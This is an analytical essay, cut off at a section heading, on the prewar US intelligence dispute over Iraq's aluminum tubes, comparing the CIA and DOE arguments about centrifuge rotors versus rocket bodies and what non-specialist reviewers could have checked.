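# The Iraq aluminum tubes dispute: how non-specialists chose between experts

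## What Iraq tried to buy and who disagreed about it

In 2001 and 2002, US government agencies disagreed about why Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) believed the tubes were parts for gas centrifuges, machines that can enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy (DOE), whose laboratories held most of the country's centrifuge expertise, thought they were more likely bodies for small artillery rockets. Most of the intelligence agencies sided with the CIA, and the tubes became the main evidence for "reconstitution", the claim that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program. The administration of President George W. Bush used that claim to argue for the invasion of March 2003.

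Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from two official inquiries. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004, after its staff interviewed more than 200 people. A presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction published its *Case Study* of Iraq in March 2005. The commission had read articles from the president's daily intelligence brief that the White House had refused to show the senators. It attributed the misjudgment of Iraq's nuclear program chiefly to the failure to work out why Iraq wanted the tubes. It also reported that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that the tubes were for 81 mm rockets and found no evidence that anyone intended them for centrifuges.

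### The order and the seizure

David Albright (2003), in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*, reconstructed the purchase largely from interviews with the middlemen. In 2000 Iraq's Military Industrialization Commission, the state body in charge of arms production, gave a Baghdad trader about $900,000 to buy 60,000 tubes at $15 each. The trader turned to a company in Amman, Jordan, which found an Australian dealer over the internet. The dealer represented an aluminum mill in southern China. Iraq wanted tubes 81 mm in diameter, which the mill did not make. The mill sent 70 mm samples, the standard size for US and Canadian rockets in NATO, but the buyers insisted on 81 mm.

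The buyers specified 7075-T6, a very strong and hard aluminum alloy (the T6 stands for a heat treatment). According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, each tube was to be 900 mm long, with an outer diameter of 81 mm, an inner diameter of 74.4 mm and walls 3.3 mm thick. The buyers also wanted the tubes to have a thin protective oxide coating, made with chromic acid, and to be wrapped in wax paper in their crates.

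The mill struggled with the coating and by May 2001 had made only about 2,000 tubes. By then Australian officials had approached the dealer and obtained a sample. The first container left Hong Kong on 26 May. Within days a Chinese official telephoned the mill and asked it to stop production. The dealer told Albright that, according to plant officials, Washington was prepared to use military force to stop the shipment. Jordanian authorities seized the container in June, so US intelligence had tubes it could measure.

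When the dealer asked what the tubes were for, the Amman company answered that a Canadian firm would machine them into flanges and pulleys for cars. The story was false, but Iraq had reason to hide the tubes' purpose whether they were meant for rockets or for centrifuges. Tubes of this kind of aluminum, if wider than 75 mm, were on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, because they could have nuclear uses. UN Security Council resolutions passed after the 1991 Gulf War barred Iraq from importing them. According to Albright, Iraq could have such tubing only if it came through the UN, for a permitted purpose, with inspectors keeping watch. Iraq met none of those conditions, so an order for rocket bodies was just as illegal as an order for centrifuge parts.

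### A rotor and a rocket body

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is about 1 percent heavier. A bomb needs uranium that is mostly uranium-235, and a gas centrifuge separates the two forms by weight. Uranium hexafluoride gas enters a thin-walled upright tube called the rotor. As the rotor spins, the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall slightly more than the lighter ones, so gas from nearer the middle is a little richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so an enrichment plant passes it through a long chain of them, called a cascade, and the rotors run day and night for years.

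The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gives a speed of 90,000 revolutions a minute for one early rotor design whose inner diameter was close to that of the Iraqi tubes. At that rate the wall moves at about 350 meters a second, roughly the speed of sound in air, and each gram of it pulls outward with a force more than 300,000 times its weight. For a thin tube, the stress in the metal is ρv², the density of the metal times the square of the wall's speed. A thicker wall has more metal to bear the load, but the added metal increases the load in proportion, so the stress stays the same. To stay in one piece, a rotor needs a material that is strong for its weight. Designers want the rotor light because extra thickness mostly adds energy to the spinning mass and strain on the bearings.

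The rotor's balance matters as much. At 90,000 revolutions a minute, one extra gram on one side of the wall pulls sideways with a force of about 3,300 newtons, the weight of a third of a metric ton, and the direction of the pull rotates 1,500 times a second. A rotor that is slightly bent, or slightly thicker on one side, can shake itself and its bearings to pieces.

The body of a small unguided rocket is also a metal tube under stress, but the stress comes from gas pressure and lasts only as long as the fuel burns. The tube serves as the combustion chamber. The maker coats the inside with insulation and fills it with solid propellant, or slides in a ready-made charge. As the propellant burns, pressure builds and gas rushes out of a nozzle at the back, driving the rocket forward. The tube must hold that pressure without bursting, and it should be light, because a heavy casing shortens the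 rocket's range. Nothing steers the rocket after launch, so the tube should also be straight and uniform so that a salvo lands where the crew aimed it. The stress is pr/t, the pressure times the tube's radius divided by the thickness of the wall, so a thicker wall does reduce it. The Department of Energy drew the same distinction between stress from rotation and stress from internal pressure in *Iraq*, a technical note dated 13 September 2002.

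Iraq already had a rocket of this sort, the Nasser 81, which it fired from the ground in salvos. Its engineers had copied the design from the Medusa, an Italian air-to-ground rocket. Rocket bodies and centrifuge rotors both require tubes that are strong, light, straight and round, so a person could not have told by looking at a seized tube which use the buyer had in mind.

### The parties

WINPAC, the CIA's center for weapons intelligence, argued that the tubes were for centrifuges. Other analysts there signed off on this view, but the first assessment drew largely on the work of one WINPAC centrifuge analyst. DOE's Office of Intelligence disagreed, supported by engineers at national laboratories such as Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Both camps had specialists, people with working knowledge of the exact technology in dispute.

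The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC), the government's designated authority on conventional ground weapons, including rockets, judged that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies and were probably not for rockets. Since the government's official centrifuge experts thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges either, anyone who wanted to defer to the experts still had to decide which ones.

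The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, sided with the CIA. Its analysts had found WINPAC's presentation "very compelling". According to Albright, the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) accepted the judgment of DOE's technical experts. Outside the US government, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also agreed with DOE. Its inspectors had worked in Iraq through most of the 1990s and knew both the old centrifuge program and the factory that made the Nasser rockets.

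The people above the analysts had no means of checking the engineering. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, ran the CIA and was formally head of all US intelligence. He testified to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that he had not known of the debate until mid-September 2002, nearly a year and a half after it began. The White House received the CIA's papers and took the case to the public. Congress had to vote on whether to authorize a war, and *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) points out that it was Congress that asked for a joint assessment by all the agencies. Anyone in this position can be called a generalist reviewer, meaning someone who must accept or reject a technical claim without the training to test it. DIA and INR were largely in the same position on centrifuges, though the people they served treated their verdicts as expert opinion.

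### The surprise of 1991

An earlier intelligence mistake influenced the whole dispute. In November 1990, two months before the Gulf War, the US agencies had not detected Iraq's formal, coordinated nuclear program, so they judged that Iraq would probably not have a weapon until the late 1990s. The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear* volume of 2004 describes a program with several thousand staff, a plant at Tarmiya where Iraq was starting up equipment for enriching uranium with electromagnets, and a single centrifuge running on a test stand. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also begun a crash project to make one bomb from its research reactor fuel, though it never came close to finishing.

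Iraq left the extent of the program out of its declaration to the UN in April 1991. At the end of May, Hussein Kamil, the official in charge, ordered the incriminating documents and equipment gathered, and staff hid them in scattered places. Iraq admitted to the large enrichment program only after IAEA inspectors confronted it with evidence and seized components that June and July. American bombers had missed the main centrifuge research site because nobody in the coalition knew where it was.

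Analysts learned from the discovery that finding nothing in Iraq was weak evidence that nothing was there. That was a fair lesson from 1991, but it also made reassuring evidence hard to accept, since a successful deception would look reassuring too. The National Intelligence Council later wrote, in an account quoted in the commission's *Case Study*, that analysts in 2002 feared that "they may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991".

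Even so, the agencies did not report during the 1990s that Iraq had revived its bomb program. UN inspectors left in December 1998, after what the National Security Archive describes as Iraqi harassment and refusal to cooperate, and two years later the agencies still saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps toward reviving the program. According to an October 2004 New York Times investigation, nobody at the start of the Bush administration, when the tubes appeared, believed that Saddam Hussein had stopped wanting nuclear weapons, but the agencies agreed that he had not resumed work on building them.

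### From the first paper to the invasion

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reconstructed the sequence of papers, most of them secret at the time.

- 10 April 2001: The CIA wrote that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". It did not explain why, and it conceded that aluminum would be a step backward from the steel centrifuges Iraq had been ready to mass-produce in 1991.
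- 11 April 2001: DOE replied that the tubes were only marginally wide enough for a practical centrifuge and more likely had another use. It had not yet found a product that matched them exactly. It added that Iraq could not legally import them in any case.
- 9 May 2001: DOE reported a match. Iraq had bought similar tubes before, to make 81 mm rockets.
- 14 June 2001: The CIA acknowledged rocket bodies as a possible but less likely use.
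- 2 July 2001: After the seizure, the CIA wrote that the tubes matched the Zippe centrifuge, a published design from the 1950s, and far exceeded the needs of any known conventional weapon. At least nine more CIA papers over the next year added nothing to this argument, and most of them went only to senior policymakers.
- 17 August 2001: DOE published an eight-page analysis that called a centrifuge use "credible but unlikely".
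- 30 November 2001: A DIA analyst and an NGIC analyst judged rockets an unlikely use. The paper, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Iraq* (2001), also estimated that Iraq could build a working cascade from the tubes in five to seven years.
- 1 August 2002: The CIA set out its reasons in some detail for the first time, in a single page. A much longer paper followed in September.
- 8 September 2002: Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser, told CNN that the tubes were really suited only to nuclear weapons programs. Members of the Senate committee asked for the joint assessment the same month.
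- October 2002: The agencies issued that assessment, a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), in which most of them endorsed the CIA's reading and DOE and INR dissented.
- 27 November 2002: Inspectors returned to Iraq under a Security Council resolution that gave it, in the words of a United Nations record, a "final opportunity" to disarm. In two months the IAEA carried out 139 inspections at some 106 locations, and UN News (2003) reported that the tubes were a primary focus.
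- 5 February 2003: Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case against Iraq to the Security Council.
- 7 March 2003: Mohamed ElBaradei, director general of the IAEA, told the Council that extensive investigation had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets.
- 17 March 2003: Inspections stopped, as the IAEA (2003) recorded in its next report to the Council. The invasion began two days later.

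The CIA reached its conclusion before it had a tube to examine. DOE objected within a day, and within a month it had identified a rocket as an alternative use for the tubes. By the end of 2001 both sides had put their main arguments on paper, ten months before the NIE and more than a year before the war, so the people who had to decide had enough time and expert advice. But the experts on both sides were confident, and the decision-makers could not check the engineering themselves. How should someone who cannot test an expert claim choose between experts who contradict each other?

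## Usable in a centrifuge or meant for one: the technical evidence

The experts agreed that a good workshop could turn the tubes into centrifuge rotors, but they disagreed about whether Iraq had ordered them for that purpose. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, every intelligence agency believed that the tubes could be used as rotors if Iraq modified them. DOE had conceded this in its first paper, in April 2001.

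In practice, agreement that the tubes were usable in a centrifuge strengthened the claim that they were meant for one. When the CIA told senior policymakers that the agencies disagreed, it added that they all thought the tubes could work in a centrifuge. The presidential commission found that this shared view led many CIA and DIA analysts to treat the tubes as evidence that Iraq was restarting its program. In the NIE, the majority listed more evidence that the tubes could work: a laboratory had spun a similar tube at high speed, the inner diameter was close to that of a known rotor, and Iraq had pressurized tubes enough to stress the metal about as much as spinning would.

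The pressure tests were weak evidence that Iraq meant the tubes for centrifuges. A rotor of this alloy turning at 90,000 revolutions a minute carries a stress of about 340 megapascals, and one of the Iraqi tubes would reach the same stress at an internal pressure of roughly 300 atmospheres. But DOE pointed out that rocket makers routinely test motor casings with water under pressure. Centrifuge makers instead spin their rotors and check them for balance and flaws. The CIA's contractors thought Iraq's test pressures were too high for a rocket, but according to DOE, nobody had given the contractors the data on rocket motors.

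The fact that a tube could be used in a centrifuge is evidence that it was meant for one only to the extent that tubes bought for other uses couldn't be, and rocket bodies often could. The US Navy's Hydra 70 rocket has a body of 7075-T6 aluminum, 70 mm across with walls 1.8 mm thick. Albright lists a 1950s rotor by Gernot Zippe, the designer whose centrifuge the CIA kept citing, that was also 70 mm across, with walls 1 mm thick. The American rocket is closer to this Zippe rotor in diameter and wall thickness than the Iraqi tubes were.

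To show that the tubes were meant for centrifuges, and not just usable in them, the CIA also needed to show that they were wrong for rockets. The NIE majority said that the tubes' material, dimensions and tolerances "far exceed the requirements for non nuclear applications". This would have been strong evidence if it had been true.

### The dimensions side by side

Most of the measurements below come from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Those for Iraq's steel and carbon-fiber rotors come from Albright, with the outer diameters calculated from the inner diameters and wall thicknesses. All measurements are in millimeters.

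| Tube or rotor | Length | Inner diameter | Outer diameter | Wall | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq ordered, 2000–2002 | 900 | 74.4 | 81 | 3.3 | 7075-T6 aluminum |
| Tubes Iraq declared for the Nasser 81 rocket, 1996 | 900 | 74.4 | 81 | 3.3 | 7075-T6 aluminum |
| Closest Zippe rotor | 332 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 1 | 2000-series aluminum, T6 |
| Beams rotor | about 900 | 69.85 | 76.2 | 3.175 | Duralumin |
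| Iraq's oil-bearing rotor, late 1980s | 651 | 84 | 96 | 6 | Duralumin |
| Iraq's steel rotor | 620 | 145.5 | about 146 | 0.35 | Maraging steel |
| Iraq's carbon-fiber rotor | 614 | 145.85 | about 148 | 1 | Carbon fiber |

The Beams rotor is named after Jesse Beams, an American who developed centrifuges during the Second World War. Iraq's oil-bearing machine was derived from his. Published figures for this family vary. Albright describes a wartime Beams rotor 1,016 mm long with a wall thickness of 6.4 mm, and an Iraqi version less than 500 mm long and 100 mm in diameter. Duralumin is an older, weaker aluminum alloy, and maraging steel is a very strong steel that Iraq had tried to use for more advanced rotors.

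The ordered tubes match the rocket tubes in every column. Their inner diameter is within 0.2 mm of the Zippe rotor's, but they have little else in common with it. They resemble the Beams rotor in length and wall thickness but not in diameter. The CIA's case took one dimension from Zippe and two from Beams, but a centrifuge builder has to settle on one design. It is not hard to find a partial match for most tubes of roughly this size when there are several designs to compare them with. At the meeting to coordinate the NIE, DOE's analysts asked which design Iraq was going to build. The WINPAC analyst replied that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that one could not speculate. The CIA's contractors could not choose a design either.

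The alloy listed in the rocket row was less certain in 2002 than it looks now, though there was little reason to doubt the measurements. Iraq had said that its old tubes were 7075-T6, but the IAEA had not tested them. The WINPAC analyst believed that it had, and that the results showed a weaker metal. DOE and the IAEA told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that those tests were on other tubes. The inspectors had seen no reason why Iraq would falsely declare that its tubes were made of a restricted material, which would subject them to controls. They eventually tested the old tubes and found that they were 7075-T6, and the US government learned of this in February 2003.

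### Diameter

The CIA's strongest numerical evidence was the tubes' inner diameter, which it compared with that of a Zippe centrifuge. DOE answered that this centrifuge was a laboratory device that had run alone and only briefly, and that Zippe himself thought it too inefficient for practical use. The Iraqi tubes were narrower than the rotor of any deployed centrifuge and about half as wide as the rotor Iraq had tested in 1990.

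A narrow rotor also has to be short, because one much longer than about five times its diameter bends and resonates as it speeds up, unless flexible bellows join its sections. Albright puts the limit for an 81 mm rotor at about 400 mm, so Iraq would have had to cut the tubes. A short rotor also separates less uranium than a long one spinning equally fast.

Some specialists also expected such a narrow machine to lose more gas from the top of the rotor. A retired Oak Ridge expert, E. von Halle, calculated how many extra machines such losses would require. If 0.1 percent of the gas escapes, a plant making 90 percent enriched uranium needs about 1.7 times as many machines, so one designed for 25,000 would need about 43,000. A plant making 5 percent enriched uranium needs only 1.06 times as many. The gas must pass through many more stages to reach bomb grade, and the losses accumulate.

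Iraq might still have tried to build centrifuges from the tubes, even though the choice looked stupid to American engineers. WINPAC's analysts reasoned that Iraq would build what it could rather than what was best, and that aluminum machines were the only ones it had built without much foreign help. The record partly supports them. Only four of the roughly 60 maraging steel rotors Iraq had made passed inspection. It had imported its carbon-fiber rotors, and the Iraq Survey Group judged that it could not produce suitable carbon fiber in 1991. The CIA had also noted in April 2001 that Iraq had enriched uranium with electromagnets before the Gulf War, long after other countries had given up that method.

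DOE replied that the aluminum machines had not worked. Iraq's oil-bearing centrifuge vibrated, leaked at the seals and never came close to its intended speed, and Iraq dropped it in 1989 without ever putting uranium gas into it. Nobody had run a cascade of Beams machines. But Iraq had full drawings for the carbon-fiber machine and a prototype that ran. DOE was assuming that Iraqi engineers would build on what they had learned. That seems the better assumption, but it is partly a guess about what the engineers would do rather than a technical finding.

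### Wall thickness

A known Zippe-type aluminum rotor has a wall about 1 mm thick. The Iraqi tubes' walls were more than three times as thick. The CIA argued that rotors could have thicker walls, citing the Beams rotor, whose wall was 3.175 mm thick, and inferring from Zippe's incomplete published report that some of his walls might have been as thick as 2.8 mm. DOE's analysts contacted Zippe, who told them that none of his were thicker than 1 mm.

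The extra thickness matters because it mostly adds useless weight to a rotor. An Iraqi tube cut to Zippe's length would weigh about 750 grams, compared with about 220 grams if its wall were 1 mm thick. DOE estimated that the extra metal would triple the energy of the spinning rotor, and that Iraq would need a long time to develop bearings and dampers for it.

Iraq could instead have thinned the tube walls. The WINPAC analyst proposed something close to this when he presented his case to the IAEA in Vienna in July 2001. According to Albright, DOE experts had told the analyst that he had left the end caps and an internal baffle out of the rotor's weight. He added the caps and offset their weight by thinning the wall from 3.3 mm to 1.0 mm. That made the rotor plausible, but Iraq would have had to machine away about 70 percent of the metal it had bought. It also undercut the rest of his case,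 since the machining would have destroyed the original surface, coating and wall tolerance.

The tubes' 3.3 mm walls were the same thickness as those of the Nasser 81 rocket and the Italian rocket it was modeled on, the Medusa. The Army's rocket analysts at NGIC thought the walls were too heavy for a rocket, but they did not know the Nasser 81's dimensions.

### Tolerances

The CIA's strongest evidence was the tight tolerances Iraq required for the tubes. A tolerance is how far a part may deviate from its specified size, and tighter tolerances make parts more expensive. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the original Italian rocket tube could exceed its specified outer diameter by up to 0.4 mm and its inner diameter by up to 0.5 mm. After 2000, Iraq allowed only 0.1 mm on each. The CIA asked why anyone would demand such precision for a cheap, single-use rocket that rarely hits its target.

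Engineers who design American rockets agreed that the request was excessive. They told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the tubes were "perfectly usable as rocket motor tubes" but did not need to be so exact. They explained that an engineer without decades of experience in rocket production tends to play safe by asking for more precision than he needs. DOE said the same of people who copy a foreign product without its drawings, as Iraq had done with its rocket. Tighter tolerances do have some use in a rocket, however. US Navy researchers considered them as a way to reduce the scatter of the Hydra 70 before choosing to spin the rocket faster, and one of the researchers told Albright that they would have improved its accuracy.

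The CIA's argument also required the tolerances to suit a rotor, and they did not. In August 2001 DOE found that several were two to five times looser than it would expect for an aluminum rotor. If Iraq meant to spin the tubes as delivered, DOE expected tolerances of around 0.01 mm. In a rotor 332 mm long that has not yet been balanced, a bore just 0.05 mm off center has the same effect as more than five extra grams on one side. At 90,000 revolutions a minute, this pulls the rotor sideways with a force about equal to the weight of 1.8 metric tons.

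The tolerances were tighter than a rocket needs and looser than a finished rotor needs. If Iraq planned to machine the tubes to their final size, as the CIA could argue, the precision of the raw tubes would hardly matter and Iraq would have had no reason to keep tightening the tolerances. Albright also notes that the CIA had already concluded in 2001 that the tubes were for centrifuges. It based that conclusion on an order with looser tolerances, whose tubes turned out to be rough on the inside, and began to stress the tightening only when later orders came to light.

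The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepted that the tolerances were unusual for rockets but concluded that several other explanations were just as likely as centrifuges. That seems fair. A tight tolerance calls for an explanation, but it doesn't follow that centrifuges need it just because rockets don't.

### The coating

Iraq specified that the tubes be anodized, or coated with oxide. The CIA noted that Iraq had used anodized pumps in its earlier centrifuge work, and CIA and DIA analysts said that Iraqi officials seemed to believe the rotors needed a coating too. To support this, the analysts gave the Senate's investigators a report from a human source, which the CIA had circulated in November 2002, a month after the NIE.

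DOE replied that bare aluminum withstands uranium hexafluoride and that a coating would only add uncertainty to the design. Zippe told its analysts that he had not anodized his rotors. The human source had earlier said that Iraq used anodizing in its work on gaseous diffusion, a different enrichment method.

The coating was slightly odd for rockets too. Iraq had bought its tubes bare in the 1980s and planned to coat them after cutting the threads, since machining damages a coating. The Hydra 70 has a painted body. Iraq appears to have changed its practice because of rain. Thousands of the old tubes had corroded in outdoor storage at the Nasser works, and pitted tubes could make a rocket stick in its launcher or explode. An investigator from Baghdad's University of Technology blamed stacking bare tubes on their sides, touching one another. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the shipping requirements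 were based on his advice on preventing corrosion. The careful wrapping, which looked like protection for a delicate machine part, was also meant to prevent corrosion.

### Quantity

Iraq first sought 60,000 tubes and later 114,000. The CIA concluded that Iraq was planning a very large enrichment plant. DOE thought the number was too large for any plant Iraq could build. It calculated that making 60,000 centrifuges would take well over a decade, even at 20 good ones a day.

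How many machines a weapon would take depends on the efficiency one assumes, and the published figures differ:

- DOE, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reports it, put the need at more than 12,000 to 16,000 centrifuges for 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one weapon.
- Oak Ridge National Laboratory calculated 10,000 to 14,000 machines for one weapon a year.
- The NIE, as Albright reports it, gave 25,000 machines for two weapons a year.
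- DOE also told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that 10,000 to 20,000 tubes would be enough for two weapons a year.

The last figure looks low beside the others, perhaps because it counts tubes and not machines, since a 900 mm tube is long enough for two rotors of the permitted length. On DOE's figure of 12,000 to 16,000 centrifuges, each would yield about two grams of bomb material a year. DOE knew of only two organizations, in Russia and in western Europe, that had ever operated more than 10,000. One DOE analyst was so doubtful that his first reaction was "we should just give them the tubes".

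The CIA answered that Iraq habitually bought more than it needed and expected to reject many tubes, so an order of 60,000 might yield 10,000 to 20,000 good ones. That is possible, but a plant of 25,000 machines also needs 25,000 outer casings, 50,000 bearings and 50,000 end caps, many of them made of restricted materials. Iraq was sending out the tubes' specifications by ordinary fax, so one would expect Western intelligence to have noticed at least some orders for these other parts, but it had found none.

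An order of 60,000 tubes was large but not strange for a rocket program. Iraq had held 160,000 of the same tubes in 1989. It was making about 50 rockets a day, or 10,000 a year, so the new order would have lasted about six years. Albright reports that by the end of 2002, corrosion and rocket production had left Iraq with only about 7,000 good tubes.

### What an exact match is worth

The rocket tubes in the second row of the table should have changed a reviewer's view substantially. How much depends on how seriously the reviewer takes the possibility of a trick. The arithmetic below uses illustrative numbers to show this trade-off.

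Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations by a ratio, which here is the probability of the evidence if the tubes are for centrifuges divided by its probability if they are for rockets. Suppose a reviewer in 2001 remembers how much Iraq hid before 1991 and starts at 3 to 1 for centrifuges. The reviewer then learns that the tubes would be usable as rotors. If tubes meant for centrifuges are certain to be usable as rotors and tubes meant for rockets have an even chance of being so, the ratio is 2. Multiplying the starting odds by 2 gives 6 to 1.

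The next piece of evidence is that the tubes match, in every dimension and in alloy, those of a rocket Iraq already makes. If Iraq wants rockets, let the probability of such a match be 0.5, since it might have been ordering for a new or altered model. If Iraq wants rotors and chose the dimensions for them, a match would be a coincidence, so let its probability be 0.02, which is probably too high. The odds in favor of centrifuges then fall to 6 × 0.02 / 0.5, or 0.24 to 1, a probability of about 19 percent.

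Suppose the reviewer now allows a 20 percent chance that Iraq, if it wanted rotors, would copy the rocket's dimensions as a cover story. A buyer imitating a rocket maker would produce a match as often as a real one, with probability 0.5. The probability of a match given centrifuges is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.116, and the odds are about 1.4 to 1.

| What the reviewer takes into account | Odds for centrifuges | Probability |
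|---|---|---|
| Starting view | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The tubes are usable as rotors | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| They match known rocket tubes, with no cover story | 0.24 to 1 | 19% |
| They match, with a 20% chance of a cover story | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |

With these numbers, even a 13 percent chance of a cover story undoes most of the effect of the match and makes the two explanations equally likely. Taking deception seriously therefore did not in itself make the CIA's analysts irrational. Iraq had deceived inspectors in 1991, and Mahdi Obeidi, the former head of its centrifuge program, was still hiding a set of centrifuge drawings and parts at his home.

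Even allowing for a cover story, the match lowers the probability that the tubes were meant for centrifuges from 86 percent to 58. If the reviewer were certain that Iraq would copy a rocket to disguise a centrifuge purchase, the probability would stay at 86 percent. The match could raise it only if a disguised centrifuge buyer were more likely than a real rocket maker to order matching tubes, and it is hard to see why that would be so.

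The presidential commission criticized analysts for treating evidence that the tubes were for rockets as evidence that Iraq was lying to hide a centrifuge program. The National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC) called Iraq's talk of rockets a poorly disguised cover story, and reasoned that Iraq was offering it because it knew that its nuclear plan had leaked. The CIA told senior officials that Iraq had set up a cover story to hide the tubes' true nuclear use. In the commission's view, analysts counted facts on either side in favor of the centrifuge reading, so no discovery could have refuted it.

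Analysts could have examined separately the claim that the rockets were a cover story, and it does not hold up well. An order for rocket bodies was just as illegal, so the disguise would not have got the tubes through, and the middlemen talked of car parts instead. Copying a rocket would also have left Iraq's engineers with a narrow, thick-walled rotor. They already had 160,000 tubes suitable for such a rotor in 1989, the year they gave up on aluminum. Nor does a cover story for the tubes explain the missing bearings and end caps. Given this evidence, a figure of 20 percent looks high.

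The two-way choice leaves out the possibility that Iraq ordered the tubes for rockets and planned to divert a few thousand of them to centrifuges. In that case, a reviewer could learn nothing from the match. Albright thinks a legitimate case for this mixed purpose could have been made before inspections resumed in late 2002, but he considers it very doubtful given what came out later. It was also a weaker claim than the CIA's, because it drops the premise that the tubes were wrong for rockets.

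### What the Iraq Survey Group concluded

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group questioned the people who had ordered the tubes and those who would have had to build any centrifuges. It relied heavily on those interviews in concluding that rockets best explain the tubes. Obeidi said his team took two and a half years to understand the centrifuge design it obtained from abroad, and that he would have hesitated "a million times" before changing its size. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had run the whole nuclear weapons program before 1991, thought a centrifuge made from the tubes was possible but impractical. He added that rockets would have made a poor cover story, because Iraq had trouble importing anything.

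These men had reasons to deny a weapons program, and the investigators noted that Jafar's accounts tended to vary. The account of the tolerances is more persuasive because it came with drawings. In 2000 the head of Iraq's arms industry, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, set up a committee to address the rocket's poor accuracy. The committee decided that the rockets varied too much in weight. The permitted variation in a finished tube's mass fell from 150 grams either way in 1997 to 30 grams, which led to the diameter limits that had alarmed the CIA.

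It is less clear that this was good engineering. Some members told the investigators that the committee had tightened specifications to look effective, without working out why the rockets scattered. The engineer in charge of production feared that he would have to pay for rejected tubes, which could mean prison, so he demanded an eccentricity (roughly, unevenness in the wall) of no more than 0.05 mm, although 0.1 mm would have been enough. Several engineers thought Iraq should scrap the 81 mm rocket and make a simpler 107 mm one. But the army already had launchers for the 81 mm model, and the minister of defense wanted rockets for them.

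The Iraq Survey Group acknowledged that some evidence did not fit the rocket explanation. Iraq's older drawings showed that the rocket program had long accepted tubes with looser tolerances. In a March 2003 letter, Iraq falsely told the IAEA that rockets made from the old tubes met the new standard. A foreign intelligence service reported in 2004 that someone had asked a supplier about 84 mm tubes, which would not fit the rocket's launcher, but the investigators could not establish any clear connection with Iraq. They also pointed out that Iraq already owned 500 tons of aluminum shafts 120 mm thick, from which it could have made wider tubes.

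The oddest anomaly is that Iraq was still negotiating for high-precision tubes through a Syrian company when the war began, even though its own less exact tubes had worked well in rockets. Unable to import tubes, Iraq had begun making about 50 a day in 2002. Workers stacked them or shipped them in ordinary wooden boxes, without the wrapping Iraq had demanded from foreign suppliers. Rockets made from these tubes flew well in tests at the end of 2002, and the army approved the looser standard in January 2003.

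The investigators attributed this to bureaucratic momentum, fear of Huwaysh and the limits of Iraq's own production. If they were right, the CIA was right that a rocket did not need such precise tubes, but wrong to assume that Iraq's rocket engineers would ask only for what they needed.

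## What a non-specialist could have checked

After the war, the Iraq Survey Group could question the engineers who had ordered the tubes. In September 2002 a generalist reviewer had only the agencies' papers and whatever people would say when asked, but that was enough to test parts of the CIA's case. A technical dispute usually contains some claims that only a specialist can test and others that anyone can test by reading a document, making a phone call or asking how somebody got a result. A claim is checkable for a particular reviewer if they can find out whether it is true without first learning the specialty. For example, a minister's assistant can find out what aluminum tubes cost without knowing how to work out how much gas a rotor 74 mm wide would lose.

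The presidential commission's *Case Study* called the question of the tubes largely technical and the critical facts "known or knowable". It found most of the agencies "completely wrong" about whether the tubes suited rockets, and thought they should have realized this at the time. It considered the question of whether the tubes suited centrifuges "a closer one". But the commission was judging agencies that employed rocket analysts and centrifuge experts. A reader of an agency's papers could not necessarily have found out everything the agency could, so the commission's view needs testing claim by claim.

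### The missing column

The WINPAC centrifuge analyst drew up a chart of rotor dimensions for the CIA's presentations, and a version of it appeared in the NIE. It covered the rotors of Iraq's oil-bearing machine, the Beams design and the Zippe design. It left out the rocket tubes Iraq had declared in 1996, whose dimensions were identical to those of the new order. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said the chart also omitted the materials and the Zippe-type machine that Iraq had worked on with German help.

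A reader with no engineering knowledge could have noticed that a chart meant to show the purpose of the tubes covered only one of the two proposed purposes. A reviewer could have asked how the tubes compared with those used in rockets, and a careful reader could have filled in most of the missing column from what was already in writing. The Department of Energy had repeated the match in its note of 13 September 2002, twelve days before the agencies met to settle the text of the NIE. The NIE's own text box on NGIC's analysis mentioned that inspectors had found tubes of apparently similar dimensions, and that Iraq had described them as 7075-T6 tubes for the Nasser 81.

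NGIC's two main analysts, the government's own rocket analysts, told the commission that they had no access to the inspectors' information and had not received DOE's papers. The commission replied in its *Case Study* that the analysts could and should have searched harder.

The chart's Zippe column had another fault, which a reader could have found by subtraction. It listed inner diameters of 68.6 to 76.3 mm, outer diameters of 74.2 to 81.9 mm and a wall thickness of 2.8 mm. The inner and outer figures differ by exactly 5.6 mm, twice the wall thickness, so somebody had probably calculated one set from the other by assuming a wall thickness. According to a footnote, the CIA had inferred a range of 1 mm to about 2.8 mm for the wall, and the column used the top of that range. With the same inner diameters and a 1 mm wall, the outer diameters would be 70.6 to 78.3 mm, and Iraq's 81 mm tubes would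 be too wide to match.

In *Technical Difficulties*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Levi (2004) argued that the analysts had made simple mistakes of logic and arithmetic. He compared the CIA's use of one dimension from Zippe and two from Beams to finding a creature with a child's weight and an adult's height and concluding that it must be human. He was right about the logic. He also wrote that the thickness of Zippe's walls was public knowledge at the time, but the published report that the analysts were using did not give it, so somebody had to ask to find out.

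### Asking the inventor

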